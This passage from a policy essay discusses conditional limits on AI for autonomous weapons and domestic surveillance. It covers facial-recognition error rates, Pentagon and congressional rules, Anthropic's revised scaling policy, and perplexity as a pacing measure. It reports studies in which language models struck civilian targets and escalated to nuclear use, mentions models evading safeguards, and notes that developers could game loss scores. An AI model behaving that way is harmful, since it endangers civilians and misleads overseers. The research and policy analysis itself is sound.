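| 1 in 6,000 | NPL test, 10,000 faces on the list | 8 |
| 1 in 60,000 | NPL test, 1,000 faces on the list | 1 |
| 1 in 310,000 | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 0.2 |

The London figures are strong evidence that the system is reliable when fixed cameras are in good positions and trained officers check each alert. They cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, and they provide little evidence about cameras worn by moving officers at night. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a racial difference in error rates, but the pattern is a good reason to look for one.

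NPL found a clear difference between groups in another system, the software that British police use to search the national database of custody photographs. In results published in December 2025, searches at a low threshold for people who were not in the database still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. For black women, the rate was 9.9%. An average over all searches would have hidden these differences, so a condition for lifting a restriction needs a limit on false matches for each group as well as an overall one.

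The match threshold matters as much as the software. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. If a condition specifies an accuracy level but not a threshold, the user could undo it by changing the threshold.

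The US standards institute, NIST, tests facial recognition algorithms that companies submit. When searching good police photographs of 12 million people, the best algorithms miss well under 1% of the people they should find, at a setting that returns a false match in about 3 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not there. But those photographs are mostly posed portraits, so the results don't show how accurate the software would be on body-camera footage. A detection rate, such as the 98% in Virginia's law, means little without the false-match rate, because software that flagged everyone would detect 100% of the people on the list.

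### Tests of language models in military decisions

Researchers have begun to test language models as commanders and target selectors. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the closest to a test of targeting, ran three off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, through 90 simulated crises in three regions and recorded the targets they chose. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average number of civilian deaths the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

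Evaluators don't need a 3,000-trial test to reject a model that breaks the rules in at least one crisis in six. But Drinkall tested general-purpose models that nobody had trained or restricted for this work, so the results do not show how a purpose-built system would perform.

For a paper published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 nuclear crisis games, with 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes other research that also found that models acting as military decision-makers lean towards rapid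 escalation under time pressure.

A real crisis would have deadlines, so a test without them could have made GPT-5.2 look safe. But the models were playing a game with no real casualties, and Payne had no human players to compare them with. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the decisions of 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis with those of simulated teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

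The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios in 2025. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

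The reliability arithmetic does not apply directly to such a study, because experts disagree about when a crisis calls for escalation, so nobody can count the failures. It works for narrower questions with an agreed answer, such as whether a vehicle is an ambulance. Tests of strategic judgement can still reveal erratic or biased behaviour, which is a reason to keep a restriction, but a good result would not provide a failure rate that could justify lifting one.

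In an Air Force experiment in 2025, judges considered 97% of the best AI tool's battle plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those drawn up by people, and the AI tools worked up to 90% faster. This is good evidence for using AI to propose plans that officers then check, but no evidence for removing the officers. A 3% rate of unworkable plans is 30 times the 0.1% failure rate that 3,000 trials without a failure would rule out.

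### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own once activated, including one that an operator watches and can stop. This definition is wider than Anthropic's category of fully autonomous weapons, and a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026 uses a similar one. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

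Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before they approve fielding, they must be satisfied on several points:

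- The weapon has worked in realistic tests, including against an enemy taking countermeasures.
- It completes an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions.
- Its design makes failures unlikely and limits their consequences.
- Operators have suitable training and a control system they can understand.
- Lawyers have reviewed it.

Any later change to the weapon requires further testing to check that its safety features still work. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new senior review.

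The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons do not need the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, although an officer who has seconds to consider a recommendation may in practice follow it.

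The directive gets much of the procedure right. It names the decision-makers, calls for tests against an adapting enemy and covers updates. But it sets no numerical standard for reliability, leaving officials to choose one for each weapon that fits the consequences of an unintended attack. There is a good argument for this, because a rate of unintended attacks suited to a missile interceptor over the sea would be reckless for a drone over a city. Still, the Pentagon could set a figure for each weapon before testing and disclose it at least to Congress. Without one, officials can decide what counts as enough after they have seen the results, much as the FDA could when it asked for a sensitive pig virus test without saying how sensitive.

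The directive is also easy to change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated version of the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September. Under a 2023 law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but it does not need its consent.

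### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would remove some of that freedom. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would put the review process for autonomous weapons into law, along with standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

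The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries and are sufficiently robust to minimize failures". Again, the requirement sets no numerical threshold. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and a test requirement achieves little without the staff to run 3,000 varied trials.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the measure, which Senator Mark Kelly promoted, would effectively override Trump's order by preserving human involvement, though this may overstate the measure's effect. A law would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews on its own. But the Arms Control Association notes that the same text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no clear definition.

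The House took a looser approach in the draft that committee leaders released in May. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive itself. The new rules would sort systems by risk and match testing to the consequences of failure, so they would be a natural place to set a failure rate for each category. They would also fill a gap in the directive by covering AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. But the draft asks for ways to field systems "rapidly" after material changes to their models or data, which is when earlier test results are least dependable. No programme would have to stop while officials wrote the rules. Until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would tell Congress twice a year which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

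Neither version had become law by early December 2026, so the directive remained Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. But on 14 July a vote to take it up in the full Senate failed, with 50 in favour, 46 against and 60 needed. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 to 212, mainly along party lines. Its Republican leaders planned to merge it with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's.

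Another Senate bill, Vincent reports, would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million to disclose when models already in use act autonomously without prompting or evade safeguards. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October. Companies would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they judged it material. If someone counts the failures, these reports could supplement testing, because field use puts models through far more varied trials than any test range.

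### Why surveillance needs a different condition

Unlike an unreliable weapon, which does harm when it fails, mass surveillance can do harm when it works. Better accuracy protects people from being mistaken for somebody else, but it doesn't help those who object to the government knowing where they go and whom they meet, and it makes that knowledge more complete. In London, the system produced ten false alerts in 3.1 million scans, so misidentification is no longer a strong objection to using it more widely. A rule that police delete the face data of people who match nobody on the list keeps the system from becoming a record of everyone's movements.

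Reliability tests still have a limited use here. Engineers can check whether a system deletes what it should, or whether it gathers more about Americans than its user intended, the technical worry Amodei raised in private. Passing these tests would show that a system follows its instructions, but the dispute is about which instructions a government may give.

The condition therefore has to concern the law, but it can still be specific. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. As Amodei pointed out, federal agencies can still buy similar data without one. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not act. Anyone can check whether such a law is in force without running a trial.

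A condition that asked only for "a law" would be a mistake, because Congress could pass one that authorised the surveillance. Microsoft's wait for a national law on facial recognition left a similar question open. The condition would have to specify what the law must contain, such as a court order before an agency searches combined records on people it does not suspect, and an outside body with the power to inspect the searches. The defence bill is unlikely to include such safeguards. The Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's text less specific about protection from domestic surveillance than the rival proposals from other Democratic senators.

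## What should a developer's conditional commitment say?

AI developers have already written one kind of conditional commitment, the scaling policy, in which a company promises to hold back more capable models until it has safeguards to match. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and removed its central promise in February 2026.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then rules. If a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic defined the second and third levels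 in detail but left the later ones mostly undefined.

The detailed part of the commitment worked. To meet the third level, Anthropic (2026) built filters that block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons, and it began applying that level in May 2025. It says it took precautions even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

In version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the vaguer part, its promise to pause. It explained that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no single company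 could put some of the later safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a further reason, that a pause by one developer while careless rivals carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on, and adds a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require such a review. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

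The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The employee who led the policy's rewrite answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had too easily come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

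Anthropic had always planned to revise the policy, so changing it was not a breach. But the new version took effect the day the company announced it, whereas NIH had to publish proposed changes to its recombinant DNA rules 30 days before its committee discussed them. That same day, Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to drop the two military limits, which Anthropic kept. Anthropic may have kept those limits but revised the policy because refusing a use loses a company some customers, while pausing training alone can lose it its place among the leading developers.

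### The drafter's choices

A drafter can define a commitment's scope by product, customer or use. Products are easy to name, but a general-purpose model is one product with thousands of uses, and a narrow name leaves gaps, as when Amazon paused face comparison without mentioning face search. A limit by customer is easy to enforce because a company knows whom it sells to, but it also blocks harmless work, such as planning an army hospital's shifts, and can miss similar customers, as Microsoft's ban on state and local police leaves out federal agents. A limit by use matches the concern most closely, but the company often cannot see how its product is used, and a badly chosen boundary lets people carry on just outside it, as English drillers can by using less fluid. A limit by use is still right for a general-purpose model, provided the drafter lists some borderline cases and decides them in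 advance.

The condition can be technical, legal or both. The parties can meet a technical condition through their own work, as companies did after 1997 by developing tests for pig viruses, but it suits only objections that a measurement could answer. A legal condition suits a dispute over what a government may do, but somebody else has to act, and California has waited since 1976 for a federal nuclear waste site. If a condition has two halves joined by "and", the pause lasts until both are met, whereas with "or", as in the biologists' letter of 1974, meeting the easier half can end it. A company with two objections would do better to write two commitments. Any type of condition needs a figure or a list. British ministers asked for "compelling" evidence on fracking, and they lifted and restored the moratorium on the basis of the same review.

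The commitment should also give a budget for the work and state what the company will do if the customer declines to share the cost. A developer that pays alone can run only simulations, and a buyer may distrust its results. If the customer pays for everything, it controls the findings. Splitting the cost gives both a stake, but either can then stall by withholding its half. The American halt in nuclear testing lasted partly because Congress paid for a substitute for the tests.

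The company knows its model best and can judge most quickly whether the condition has been met, but it would be judging its own case, as the bird flu researchers did in 2013. A government department has more legitimacy, but in military work it is also the buyer, and officials may set aside a finished review, as Louis Sullivan did with fetal tissue research. An outside panel avoids both problems, but it may not last. Officials let the IVF ethics board lapse, and most of Axon's ethics board resigned over drones, so a commitment should also provide for replacing whoever judges the condition.

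A deadline forces a decision, but a customer can wait out a limit that simply ends on a set date. The right length is also hard to guess, as with the ten-year halt that therapy developers proposed for edited embryos. A review date is better because the company must then decide and explain its decision, whatever the state of the evidence. The default matters just as much, because the customer gains by stalling if the limit ends when nobody decides, and the company gains by stalling if it continues. Continuing is the safer default, since a company can always end its own limit, and Congress chose it for nuclear tests in 1992. But a company that lets the limit continue without making a decision should face some consequence, such as having to publish its reasons.

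Public reporting lets outsiders tell whether a pause is continuing because the work takes time or because the work has been neglected. Military customers will object that test results could help an enemy, and developers may not want to publicize their models' weaknesses. A short report can leave out sensitive details and still give the tester's name, the work done and the result. American health officials published so little about their virus reviews that outsiders could not tell why so few took place.

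Finally, the commitment should say how the company may change it. If nobody can amend it, its mistakes stay in place, like the clause in the 1992 law that let Indian and Pakistani tests end an American ban. But a commitment that the company can amend at will offers little assurance, as Amazon showed when it narrowed its police pause. Requiring public notice with written reasons is a reasonable compromise.

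### Two model commitments

Both texts below, including their figures, are invented examples. The first turns Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons into a condition a tester could check.

> *Illustration 1: fully autonomous weapons*
>
> 1. The company will not supply a model for any weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human taking part in the decision. This applies to every customer in every country. It does not apply where a person approves each attack.
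> 2. The company will lift the limit for one named weapon, in one named setting, if the complete weapon makes no more than two wrongful attacks in 6,300 different realistic scenarios. A wrongful attack is one on a person or object that the law of war or the commander's orders protect. A separate team, paid to defeat the weapon, must also try for 30 days and fail to cause a wrongful attack.
> 3. A named laboratory with no financial stake in the company, the customer or the weapon will run the tests. It will publish its method beforehand and the result afterwards, leaving out classified details. The company and the customer will each pay half. If the laboratory withdraws, the company will name a replacement within 90 days.
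> 4. The company will lift the limit within 30 days of a pass. If the model, weapon or setting changes substantially, the limit returns until the laboratory has repeated the tests.
> 5. The company will review the limit on 1 December 2028 and every two years after that. If no weapon has passed, the limit continues, and the company will publish what work remains and who has yet to do it.
> 6. The company may loosen these terms only after 90 days' public notice with reasons. No change will apply to a contract already under negotiation when the notice appears.

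Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 trials would still rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and would make a good system less likely to fail the test by chance. A weapon with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 only about 5%. The customer would also need its own limit on missed threats.

Better engineering would not resolve the objection to mass domestic surveillance, so the condition in the second text is a change in the law. The text refers to the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the 2024 House bill on purchased data.

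> *Illustration 2: mass domestic surveillance*
>
> 1. The company will not supply a model to any American government agency for tracking the movements, contacts or opinions of more than 1,000 people in the United States whom the agency does not individually suspect of wrongdoing.
> 2. The limit ends when a federal statute in force stops agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain (as the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have done), requires a court order before an agency searches combined records on people it does not suspect, and gives an outside body the power to inspect those searches and publish its findings. A statute that merely authorises the surveillance does not count.
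> 3. Three retired judges will decide whether a statute qualifies, within 60 days of its taking effect. The company will appoint them for fixed terms and pay them, but cannot dismiss them.
> 4. The company will review the limit every 1 December and publish the result. The limit continues unless the judges have found that a statute qualifies. It returns if Congress repeals the statute or a court strikes it down.
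> 5. The company may loosen these terms only on the notice required in Illustration 1.

The two commitments would respond differently to the same events.

| Event | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| The customer refuses joint testing | The limit continues, and the company reports the refusal at the next review | No effect |
| A competitor accepts the work | The limit continues | The limit continues |
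| The weapon passes the test | The limit ends for that weapon, setting and model version | No effect, because only a statute can end the limit |

If the customer refuses joint testing, the company can run simulations on its own, but these cannot lift the limit. A customer with other suppliers loses little by refusing, as the Pentagon showed in 2026. The commitment would still be better than Anthropic's offer, because the public could see that the customer had turned down a specific test on shared terms.

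If a competitor accepts work that a company has refused, a fair compromise is to bring the review of the company's limit forward without ending the limit. Some drafters would let the limit lapse at that point, because the company would be giving up business without preventing anything, and a careful supplier might build a safer weapon than its rival would. Anthropic used similar reasoning to drop its promise to pause. But the buyer could then end the limit just by signing with one rival, and the Pentagon quickly found several. The argument is also weaker for a refused use than for a pause in training, since a company can decline to arm drones and still build leading models.

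If the technology passed the reliability test, the company's own staff would find the result hardest to accept. Those who supported the limit because they think machines should never decide to kill would see it end as agreed. The company could still refuse to sell, but it could no longer cite reliability as its reason, and if it invented a new one, nobody would believe its next condition.

### What can make a commitment hold

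A contract term is the most direct tool, because the customer agrees to it and a court can enforce it. But the parties can amend it in private, and a powerful customer can refuse to sign, so the company should publish the clause itself. The company also needs a way to detect breaches, which Anthropic did not have at the Pentagon.

A company can write a limit into its charter, its founding legal document. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, changing the charter generally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board, so one executive could not drop the limit under pressure. But because a charter is hard to change, it is a poor place for a failure rate or a test method, and shareholders who want military revenue can still vote the limit out. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but generally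 only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that duty. A charter would work best for the rules on notice and on who judges, with the technical terms kept elsewhere.

Outside verifiers can check whether a developer keeps its side of an agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. They could confirm that nobody had trained a model for a banned use, but they couldn't check what a customer did with the model on a classified network.

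Laws bind even companies that would not make commitments voluntarily. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. This is close to the notice rule in the illustrations, except that notice can come after the change. These laws do not cover ordinary limits on military customers, and no state could dictate what the Pentagon buys.

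### Joint undertakings and antitrust

If the leading developers all made the same promise, no competitor would be left to take the work. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Six days later four paying subscribers sued the companies in California, arguing that a slower race would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They seek an injunction and triple damages.

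The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* uses no leaked documents. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as a sign of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

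Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among AI companies not to sell models for autonomous weapons might look similar, because the companies would be jointly refusing to sell to the Pentagon.

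Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an antitrust exemption, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

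The safest joint project is therefore a shared test. Companies could agree on how to measure wrongful attacks and pay for one laboratory, but each would decide alone what result to require and whether to sell. They should still seek a review letter, since *Buist* shows that a public proposal followed by public agreement can lead to a lawsuit even without a signed deal.

### Perplexity as a limit

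The latest proposal for common limits concerns how capable AI becomes, whatever its use. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). He wants each developer to stop at agreed levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems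 when the loss was about 0.76. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is roughly like going from 2.7 equally likely continuations to 2.1.

Perplexity is an attractive basis for limits because it is a single number that developers already track, and they can measure it before the later stages of training, which gives early warning. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the proposal. One thought perplexity a better basis than computing power, because developers keep getting better results from the same hardware.

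Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for good results. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers who reached a limit on loss could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

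Perplexity scores are also hard to compare. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they vary with the training data and how a model divides text into fragments. Each company also tests on its own code. A limit on perplexity would give a company near it an unusual incentive to score worse, which it could easily do by choosing harder test text.

An outside body could fix part of this by running every developer's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, which would reduce the effect of how each model divides text. No such fix would capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so loss should prompt a closer look, alongside direct tests of what models can do. Even a perfect measure would settle only when to stop, and the companies would still have to define how much monitoring is enough to start again and who decides that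 they have it.

### Two objections to conditional commitments

Critics of Anthropic argue that private firms should not set conditions on a state's military. This argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere during an operation, and Illustration 1 gives the company no such power. An independent result, not the chief executive's judgement, ends the limit, and the elected government can still change the law. The argument is stronger if every capable supplier adopts the same limit together, which is another reason for companies to set their limits separately.

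Opponents of autonomous weapons have the opposite complaint, that a conditional refusal is designed to expire. They are right that a company which accepts a failure rate has agreed in principle to build the weapon, and a company that thinks machines should never make that decision should adopt a ban. But a company can also abandon an unconditional promise, as Google did with its list of prohibited uses. If a company adopted Illustration 1 and then abandoned its limit early, anyone could point to the test that no weapon had passed.
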